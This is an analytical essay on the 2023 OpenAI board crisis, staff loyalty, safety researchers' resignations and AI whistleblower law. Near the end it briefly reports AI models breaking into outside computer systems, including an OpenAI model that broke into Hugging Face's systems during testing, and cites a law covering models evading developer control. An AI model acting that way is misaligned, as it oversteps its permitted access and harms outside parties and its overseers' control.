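The timing of Altman's dismissal made the staff less likely to accept it. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Employees who had never thought about the board's relations with Altman now had a financial stake in them.

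The directors could have waited for the sale to close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting would have raised the chance of the dismissal lasting from 30% to 50%. It would then have been worthwhile if the risk of losing their majority in the meantime was below 40%, since a 60% chance of still being able to act, times a 50% chance of the dismissal lasting, equals the 30% chance they had by acting immediately. The directors may have thought the risk was higher than that. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they weighed it against the sale, and Sutskever's account of the reaction he expected from staff suggests that he, at least, saw little need to. The reporter Keach Hagey had written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer. He corrected this under oath, saying he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

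### Keeping it secret

Sutskever's reason for hiding the discussions from Altman was that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear was reasonable because Altman had two of the six votes, counting Brockman's, and had already discussed removing Toner. With a week's notice, he could have lobbied the least certain of the other four directors, and he needed to win over only one.

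The directors kept their plan secret so that the vote would take Altman by surprise, and it did. But the secrecy also prevented them from checking the memo with the people mentioned in it, or finding out how the staff would react. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and supplied its computing power, got almost no notice. The people the directors most needed on Friday afternoon heard the news at about the same time as everyone else.

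The directors could have briefed a few people before the vote. If each person briefed had a 5% chance of warning Altman, the risk of a leak would have been 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. Suppose again that the dismissal had a 30% chance of lasting, and that support from the people briefed would have raised it to 50%. If a leak would have defeated the attempt, briefing five would have raised the overall chance of success to about 39%, while briefing twenty would have cut it to about 18%. The right five might have included Pachocki, Lightcap and someone senior at Microsoft. All five might have refused to support the dismissal, but the directors would then have learned before the vote that they couldn't run the company without Altman.

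### A clear right and a vague reason

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors could dismiss Altman. At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a nonprofit's board cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly conventional.

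Employees who accepted the board's right to act still wanted to know what Altman had done. The board's phrase, "not consistently candid", could have meant anything from fraud to a tactless email. The memo to staff ruled out malfeasance, the kind of explanation most likely to turn them against him. Employees then had only the board's phrase to go on when choosing between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them didn't know.

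The directors had some reason to say so little. Details from the memo might have exposed Murati as its main source just as she was taking over, and claims they hadn't checked could have got them sued. But they also had complaints from their own dealings with Altman, which didn't depend on her. In May 2024, six months after he returned, Toner said publicly that Altman hadn't told the board about ChatGPT's launch in advance, or that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. If the directors had given those two examples when they fired him, employees would have had something definite to argue about, and Altman would have had to answer it.

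### What the directors failed to make a fact

The announcement immediately made Altman's dismissal common knowledge at OpenAI, but it gave employees no reason to believe the dismissal would last. To make the dismissal a fact in Singh's sense, the directors needed visible support from senior people, but the announcement named only two executives as part of the new leadership. Brockman, who it said would remain, had left by that evening. By the end of the weekend, Murati was trying to reverse the decision.

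The directors' own actions then made the dismissal look less final. On Saturday, reporters wrote that the board was discussing Altman's return, which gave employees who had been ready to accept his departure good reason to wait. On Sunday, the directors named a second interim chief executive, and staff could infer that the first hadn't worked out. The new appointee was an outsider who needed time to learn the business, and so was unlikely to reassure staff that the matter was closed.

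The removal might have gone differently if Murati and several heads of research had signed the announcement and a permanent successor had appeared before the staff the same afternoon. These steps would have served the same purpose as the meetings called by the generals Singh describes. The removal might still have failed, because the directors could not have stopped Altman from telephoning his friends, and many employees may have preferred him.

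The legal step was so easy that it also made the directors' ignorance more dangerous. OpenAI's bylaws required only four votes, so the directors could dismiss Altman without learning whether anyone would follow them. A colonel planning a coup needs other officers, so he has to sound them out first, and if they all refuse he can still give up. The directors found out on the Monday, after the dismissal, when nearly all of the staff, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

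## Why OpenAI's staff sided with Altman

About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Many signed because they wanted Altman back. But by Monday, even people who distrusted him had reasons to sign, the most important of which came from Microsoft.

### Friday evening to Tuesday night

When Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned on Friday, nobody had yet offered OpenAI's staff other jobs. That made their resignations a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not accept the loss it involves. Pachocki ran research, so his departure also suggested that the company would struggle to continue as before.

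Altman flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager, joined him by phone and video. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's reporting, Lehane described the firing as a coup by rogue effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. He urged Altman to fight on social media. Chesky gave a journalist damaging information about the board.

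Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital was about to buy employees' shares, later said, "We just immediately went to war." Thrive put the deal on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft and the investment firms Sequoia and Tiger Global also wanted him back. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign, but they let the deadline pass.

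Over the weekend hundreds of employees posted hearts on X, formerly Twitter, in support of Altman, and many added the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" (Field). These posts could create common knowledge among the staff, despite Singh's doubt that Twitter can do so, because the employees worked together and were all watching the same few accounts. Each could see which colleagues had posted and be fairly sure that the others had seen it too.

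When Altman came to the office to negotiate on Sunday, D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a compromise. Altman and Nadella told him it wouldn't work. The board then issued a statement standing by its decision, and appointed Shear. Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not be returning, and dozens announced they were quitting. Microsoft soon said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and would take others who wanted to leave.

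The letter became public on Monday. Early reports counted more than 500 names, and *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) counted nearly 600. Employees cited by The Decoder (2023) said the number then rose from about 650 to 730. Sutskever had signed by the morning.

That still did not settle the matter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quotes a memo from an executive, Anna Makanju, telling staff that talks would resume the next day and that "we have a plan". On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. The letter had called for every director to resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

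### How Microsoft's offer changed the threat

An employee who resigned on Friday had to look for another job alone. By Monday, the letter stated that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (AIPressRoom). Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match their pay. OpenAI's staff were in demand anyway, but only Microsoft could offer them the chance to keep working together under Altman.

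To see why Microsoft's offer mattered, suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if everyone stays, and its value falls in proportion to the number of colleagues who leave, reaching 0 when they have all gone. Before the offer, leaving is worth 3, the value of a job somewhere else. After the offer, leaving is worth between 3 and 8, depending on how many colleagues also go to Microsoft.

| Share of colleagues who leave | Staying | Leaving before the offer | Leaving after the offer |
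|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Before Microsoft's offer, the employee should leave only if more than 70% of colleagues do. After the offer, that threshold falls to about 47%. The early count of 500 signatures was about 65% of the staff, which is between the two thresholds. If all 500 meant what they had signed, an undecided colleague with these payoffs would have stayed without the offer and left with it.

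Even with the offer, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 3 if nobody else leaves, so a walkout was not inevitable. The resignations, the hearts and the rising count gave employees the reason they needed to expect that others would go.

In December 2023 Business Insider reported that the staff's threat to move to Microsoft had largely been a bluff, because most employees did not want to work there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) says they thought of Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. They also had a lot of money at stake. Best of AI, which summarises the same report, puts typical base pay at $300,000 or more, plus $2 million in equity over four years. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and some employees doubted that it would.

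People can sincerely threaten to take an alternative they dislike. In the example, everyone is worse off at Microsoft (8) than at OpenAI before the crisis (10), so they all hope the board gives way. But if the board refuses and most of their colleagues leave, employees must choose between Microsoft and a nearly empty OpenAI. Doubts about Microsoft's promise weaken the threat without removing it. If employees expect only half of the extra 5, their threshold rises to 56%, still below 65%.

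The letter committed staff to less than many headlines implied. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that the signatories said they "may" quit. Employees could therefore sign without deciding whether they would leave, and the directors had to guess how many would. The directors could not safely test the threat, because the people who left first would have been the hardest to replace.

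### Loyalty and the share sale

The best evidence of loyalty comes from before Microsoft's offer. Four senior people resigned on Friday, and hundreds of colleagues had publicly backed Altman by the end of the weekend. Fear of a collapse is unlikely to explain all of this, because the collapse had hardly begun. But some employees may have backed Altman because they expected him to win his job back, whether or not they liked him. He had a reputation for coming out on top. The Ringer (2026) cites Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham, who wrote in 2008 that you could drop Altman on an island of cannibals and find him king five years later.

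The share sale gave almost everyone with equity a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. It was due to close at the start of December, and no money had been wired. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman and noted that employees would also lose it if they followed him to Microsoft. This helps explain why people who supposedly preferred to leave were so relieved when they didn't have to.

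But, as with Ada's shares, a purely selfish employee could have let the others sign and still benefited from the sale. The money may have mattered more because it let employees infer what their colleagues wanted. An employee who had never discussed Altman with the team next door could be fairly confident that most of that team wanted the sale to close.

The share sale also can't explain why everyone sided with Altman. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, which is plausible because he had just voted to remove Altman. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, guessed at the time that Microsoft would replace key employees' lost equity with packages of $10 million or more (*Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*). If the most senior employees expected that too, the sale gave them less reason to care where they worked. Nobody has produced evidence that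 Microsoft promised such sums.

### Silence and fear

In their letter, employees complained that the board had not clearly explained the dismissal and told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Both complaints were about how the directors had behaved since Friday, so an employee could agree with them without having any view on Altman's honesty. Leaving his honesty out of the letter probably widened the coalition, because people who admired Altman and people who merely thought the board had made a mess could sign the same document.

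Toner offered a less flattering explanation in May 2024, saying that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious interest in explaining why the staff rejected her decision, and she did not identify the employees. Some evidence supports her account. Sutskever's memo had a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for criticising Altman, although Murati herself was the source. Wccftech, citing a December article in Business Insider, reported that some employees felt pressure to sign.

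That pressure need not have come from Altman. On Friday night he could not punish anyone at OpenAI. By Monday evening he looked likely to return as their boss or to lead a group at Microsoft that they might soon have to join. The letter listed everyone who had signed, and once 730 people had done so, the 40 who had not were conspicuous. Fear of retaliation is therefore a plausible reason for the last hundred or so signatures but not for the first hundred.

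### Rosie Campbell's reason

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, also signed the letter. She later testified for Musk that the company was abandoning its commitment to safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) reports that she told the jury she signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

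Microsoft's offer therefore affected Campbell and the employee in the example in opposite ways. It gave Altman's supporters somewhere to go, and the prospect of their leaving alarmed colleagues who did not want to follow. If Campbell believed that most of the staff would leave, she had reason to think that refusing to sign would not keep the old board in charge of the technology, because the work would continue at Microsoft, where the board had no say.

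Her testimony has some weaknesses. She gave it two and a half years later, and it reconciles her signature with her criticism of the company. She was also just one person, not a representative sample of the safety staff, and the trial did not hear from such a sample. Still, she was hardly trying to please Altman, and she did not tailor everything to suit Musk either, since she said his AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did.

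Murati and Sutskever gave similar reasons. Murati testified that she backed Altman's return because the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart (Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Sutskever told the court that he cared for OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to The Slop. Messages from 2023 make these explanations more believable. On the Monday, Murati urged Nadella to publicly support the team so that it would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. She was evidently worried about the team breaking up before she had any reason to prepare for a trial.

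Campbell got little of what she wanted. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones they replaced. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left. She may still have been right to sign, since nobody knows how the same people would have fared at Microsoft.

### Sutskever and Murati change sides

Sutskever had written the case against Altman, defended the dismissal to staff on Friday and told them on Sunday that Altman would not return. By Monday morning he had signed the employees' letter. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, and said he would do everything he could to reunite the company (Gizmodo's *Microsoft Hires Altman and Employees Threaten to Leave if Altman Doesn’t Return*).

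By the time Ilya Sutskever expressed regret, the employees had revolted, the other directors had shown interest in a merger with Anthropic, and the executives had told him that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. He had not said that the accusations in his memo were false, and his regret is consistent with still believing them but thinking that acting on them had become too damaging.

Employees had not seen the memo, so they could not make that distinction. They saw one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman asking for him back. An undecided employee could reasonably conclude that the secret evidence was weak, or at least that the board was about to give in. The second inference was sound, even though the other three directors still had a majority. Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. When he asked, "For real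 this time?", she cited Sutskever's signature.

Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, and the directors explained their reasons to her again during the weekend, but she refused to put her name to the board's statement on Sunday. She was the first to sign the staff letter, which she called "our petition". Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked her whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. So the letter was partly a staff revolt and partly a move by executives who were in touch with Altman throughout.

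The staff did not know that Mira Murati was the main source for the accusations against Altman. To them, the leader chosen by the board had rejected its decision by signing the staff letter. Had they known about her role, they would have learned from her signature that a person could think Altman deceptive and still think the company needed him.

In testimony reported by Field, Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision, but Toner thought Murati's support was what would legitimise it, so each side waited for the other to act. Toner's criticism is partly fair, since Murati could have told her team that her own complaints had influenced the board. But she would have had to do so alone, without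 any public evidence from the directors, while Altman was organising a campaign against the directors. According to the New Yorker, Altman told Murati that his team was looking for damaging information about her and the others behind his removal. Altman has said that he does not remember saying this.

Murati changed sides before most employees had signed the letter, so her switch could have helped start the cascade of signatures. By the time Sutskever did the same, hundreds had probably already signed, and his switch mainly affected the board and anyone still worried about joining a losing side.

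### What 745 signatures reveal

The fact that 97% of the staff signed the letter is weak evidence of how many wanted Altman to run the company. Suppose that 99% of those who wanted him signed. If 90% of the others also signed, for whatever reason, the total of 745 signatures implies that about 75% of the staff wanted him. If 95% of the others signed, the same total implies only about 44%. These signing rates are invented, but no one has the real ones, and small changes in them greatly change the estimate.

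At least three signatories, Murati, Sutskever and Campbell, had serious reservations. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on control of highly intelligent AI, left in May 2024 and publicly complained that management had not given the team the resources it was promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team (Fortune (2024)). His departure is weaker evidence of reservations in November 2023, because he could have lost confidence in Altman during the six months in between.

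Preference falsification doesn't explain all of this. Kuran's definition fits an employee who signed under pressure from colleagues but would have voted the other way in a secret ballot. It doesn't fit Campbell, because by Monday she really did prefer Altman's return to the alternative she expected, and she might well have voted the same way in private. On Friday the question had been whether Altman should run OpenAI, but by Monday many employees thought it was whether OpenAI would continue to exist. An employee could believe that Altman shouldn't run the company and still want it to survive.

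A secret ballot on Friday afternoon, with the sale guaranteed and a capable successor in place, would have measured support for Altman himself. He might have won it comfortably. The early resignations and hearts suggest that many employees, probably a majority, really supported him, but they can't show that the share was close to 97%.

### Could an explanation have saved the dismissal?

The people who mattered most were asking why the board had fired Altman. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the board's handling "amateur city". Reid Hoffman, a former director, looked for signs of embezzlement or harassment and found none. Without a specific charge from the directors, employees were left with the claim by Altman's allies that the firing was a coup. A documented account on Friday might have made some employees wait before posting hearts in support of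 Altman, and might have given Murati the public backing she said she wanted. Her support was so valuable that a fairly small change in her behaviour could have had a large effect.

However, the people who knew most about the accusations changed sides. Murati had provided the screenshots, and Sutskever had compiled them. If the evidence did not keep these two on the board's side, a shorter, legally cautious version probably would not have persuaded several hundred employees who had shares to sell. Altman would also have disputed it, and the directors had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

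An explanation would also not have addressed the staff's reasons for backing Altman that had little to do with his honesty. Thrive could still have made its purchase depend on his return. Microsoft could still have hired him, and Nadella said Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked there or ran OpenAI. Campbell could have believed the whole memo and still signed, because she was afraid of where everyone else would go.

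An explanation for firing Altman probably would not have been enough to win over the staff. It had its best chance in the first few hours, if Murati had been willing to support it publicly, and very little chance after Microsoft's offer on Sunday night. By then the directors also needed to persuade employees that their colleagues would stay. A promise from Thrive to complete the share sale under a new chief executive, or from Microsoft not to hire the staff as a group, would have been more persuasive on that point than further evidence about Altman. The directors had secured neither promise, and both companies wanted him back.

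## Resigning and warning the public

The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 got what they wanted and stayed. Three years earlier, a smaller group had left without any public threat and founded Anthropic. In 2024 many of OpenAI's safety researchers also left, mostly one or two at a time. Neither set of departures halted OpenAI's work, but the two groups gained quite different things.

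The economist Albert Hirschman described the insiders' choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. A believable threat to leave gives complaints more force, as OpenAI's directors found. But actual departures can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries.

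Hirschman also saw that leaving some organisations doesn't free people from their effects. A researcher who quits a lab because its AI might kill everyone is still at risk from that AI. That is a reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman was wary of it because it gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, so people can use it to justify staying through almost anything. He had in mind American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but never resigned in public.

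### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, left at about the same time, as did policy director Jack Clark and several of the researchers behind GPT-3, then the company's most capable language model. In 2021 they founded Anthropic.

Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this alone would not make them safe. He has also said that he needed to trust a company's leaders, and that arguing with someone else's vision is less productive than pursuing your own with people you trust. He denies that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Sutskever's memo suggests there was also a struggle for control.

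Leaving OpenAI together gave Anthropic's founders a much better alternative to staying. A researcher who left alone would have had to fit into somebody else's lab, but the group could raise money as a working team and set its own rules. By May 2021 it had raised $124 million. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research until 2023. In September 2023 it published a policy under which it would pause if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The founders probably could not have persuaded OpenAI to adopt such a policy by arguing from inside in 2020. But the British government was also asking labs for safety policies in 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit for the later ones.

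OpenAI did not slow down. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. Losing the GPT-3 team may have delayed it somewhat, since GPT-3 came about 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. But a larger model takes longer anyway, and the departures also gave OpenAI a new competitor. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

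Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By his account, researchers at both labs can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If he is right, the people who left OpenAI over safety ended up under much the same pressure as those who stayed. However, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he worried about what the pressure would do later.

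### The safety staff leave OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling highly intelligent AI. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days.

When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial, so employees who stayed could learn very little from his departure, even though he had once voted to remove the chief executive. Leike, the head of the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic, so employees could tell that he thought the company was neglecting the team's work.

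Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left in April, and William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, in February. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of highly capable AI had gone. Miles Brundage left in October, and OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team he led, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems. Piedmont Exedra reports that the team's members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Rosie Campbell testified that she saw none that would let her concentrate on the same work.

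Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. Executives hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest and gradually cut the team's funding. Some staff speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. By that stage resignations do the company little harm, because it has already decided it can do without the work.

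The 2024 group also lacked the coordination that had made the earlier exit productive. Its members left over ten months, for different reasons and to different places, so OpenAI never had to choose between satisfying them all and losing them all at once.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million, which by his own account was about 85% of his family's wealth.

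His refusal was a costly signal because someone who only had a grudge or wanted attention would probably have taken the money. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, of whom 50 sincerely think it is dangerous and 50 have other reasons to attack it. If criticism is free, perhaps 40 of the sincere people and 30 of the others speak out, so any given critic has a 57% chance of being sincere. If criticism costs $2 million, perhaps 10 of the sincere people and 1 of the others speak out. The chance that a critic is sincere rises to 91%, but the public hears 10 sincere warnings instead of 40.

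The threat to Kokotajlo's equity made him easier to believe, but it also kept other people quiet. His willingness to risk the equity did not show that he was right about the danger, because people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Platformer noted that his only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. His confidentiality obligations may explain why he gave so little detail. Outsiders had good evidence that he was very worried, but they could learn little about the reasons.

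Vox revealed the exit terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company had told former employees that it would not do so and had released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares. His refusal is still just as strong a signal of his sincerity, since he couldn't have known he would keep them. But people who have left OpenAI since then can criticise it at less risk, so their criticism alone is weaker evidence that they are sincere.

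When signing a letter requires no sacrifice, as for the last people who signed the 2023 staff letter, the signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believes.

Coxon's resignation fell between the two. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, contrasts him with researchers who had resigned from Google and elsewhere after years of work, presumably with their shares vested. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so a sceptic could argue that he might gain from harming Anthropic, but he had accused both companies. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

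Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He didn't visibly give up anything, so his post was not a costly signal in Kokotajlo's sense. It was still believable because it reflected badly on his own team and on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares.

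Within a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both events, along with a run of disclosures that month about AI models breaking into outside computer systems. The resignation quickly made the subject common knowledge, but it is hard to say whether the executives would have acted without it.

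### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The six who stayed anonymous included all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

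The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
- It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

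The last principle was the hardest for any company to accept, because it would have let employees decide when a leak was justified. The signatories softened it by agreeing that employees should first use a proper anonymous channel once one existed. A company could have made leaks much less likely by creating that channel, which was the second principle.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, and had formed a Safety and Security Committee the week before. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* notes that the committee included many of OpenAI's directors. It was therefore not the independent body the signatories wanted. Google declined to comment. Anthropic, none of whose staff at the time had signed, promised later that year not to use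 such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. No leading lab is known to have adopted all four principles.

The anonymity made the letter less useful for organising colleagues. Someone at OpenAI who shared the signatories' worries learned that four people felt the same, but not who they were. The anonymity also showed that four employees thought signing openly was too risky, even after OpenAI had dropped its threat to people's shares.

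### Whether leaving weakens those who stay

Hirschman's example of the railway customers suggests an argument against resigning. The people who leave first over safety are often those who would have objected first, so the lab loses the people with the lowest participation thresholds (the number of others each person needs to see act before joining in). Suppose ten researchers have thresholds from 0 to 9, one each. If all of them are still at the lab when a dangerous release comes up, the first refuses to work on it and the other nine follow one by one. If the two with thresholds of 0 and 1 resigned the year before, the lowest threshold left is 2, so nobody refuses.

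If those two instead resign over the release itself, publicly and on the same day, the researcher with a threshold of 2 has seen two people act, so she refuses and the remaining seven follow. This works only if colleagues treat a resignation as equivalent to a refusal. They may not, because someone who has left can't share the blame in the next meeting. If a resignation counts for half as much as a refusal, two resignations equal only one refusal, and again nobody else refuses.

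The departures from OpenAI in 2024 mostly resembled the harmful version. They were spread over months, some of those who left said nothing critical, and until May the exit agreements discouraged them from explaining why they left. But OpenAI still had employees willing to object. Two of them warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before one of those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. New hires can have low thresholds too, especially at a company that recruits people to worry about safety.

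People who leave can also do things they couldn't do as employees. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Saunders testified before the US Senate. Brundage, who had wanted more freedom to publish, set up an organisation to promote independent audits of AI companies, and Sutskever started his own lab. Some safety researchers who stay argue that they would lose influence inside the company if they criticised it loudly in public. That may be true of researchers whose managers listen, but it was a poor reason to stay on the Superalignment team once OpenAI had stopped giving the team what it had promised.

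Resigning therefore seems most likely to help if the person has already tried and failed to change things from inside, and leaves when colleagues can act on the resignation. Leaving as a group is better, although when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, they used that advantage to start a new company, and OpenAI's remaining staff had fewer allies.

### Legal protection for warnings

In 2024 US law offered little protection to people like Kokotajlo, because it mostly covered reports of illegal conduct and the risks that worried them were not illegal. Legislators have since tried to extend protection to warnings about such risks.

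| Law | Who it covers | Protected disclosures | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Serious danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | "Substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security; breaches of the law | Proposed |
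| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. It is also unclear which employees are "responsible" for such risks. The term could cover only part of the safety team or, read broadly, anyone who works on information security. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

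A protected employee can report a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another protected employee with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate, and under the text published by FindLaw it may not use a contract to prevent such a report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards each quarter about the reports it receives, which meets part of the Right to Warn signatories' second demand.

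SB 53 doesn't protect warnings to the press or the public. If Kokotajlo were leaving today, the law would help him report his concerns to the attorney general before he left, but it wouldn't protect his interview with the New York Times. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so a large lab has more reason to fear a lawsuit for damages.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nothing illegal had happened. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have never taken that phrase to require a catastrophe. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in could probably have met that standard, but might have struggled to show a risk of 50 casualties. The bill has stayed in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator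 Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have enacted either version.

The EU's rules protect the widest range of people and can cover public statements, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The whistleblower must still have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. A researcher in San Francisco could write to the EU's AI Office but would find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

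### Whether anyone has used these laws

No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer at xAI, Musk's AI company, has sued in a California state court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot. His concerns included discriminatory bias, which would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The most prominent public accusation that a lab has broken SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

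Older laws have had some use. In July 2024, whistleblowers used rules written for the financial industry to complain to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators.

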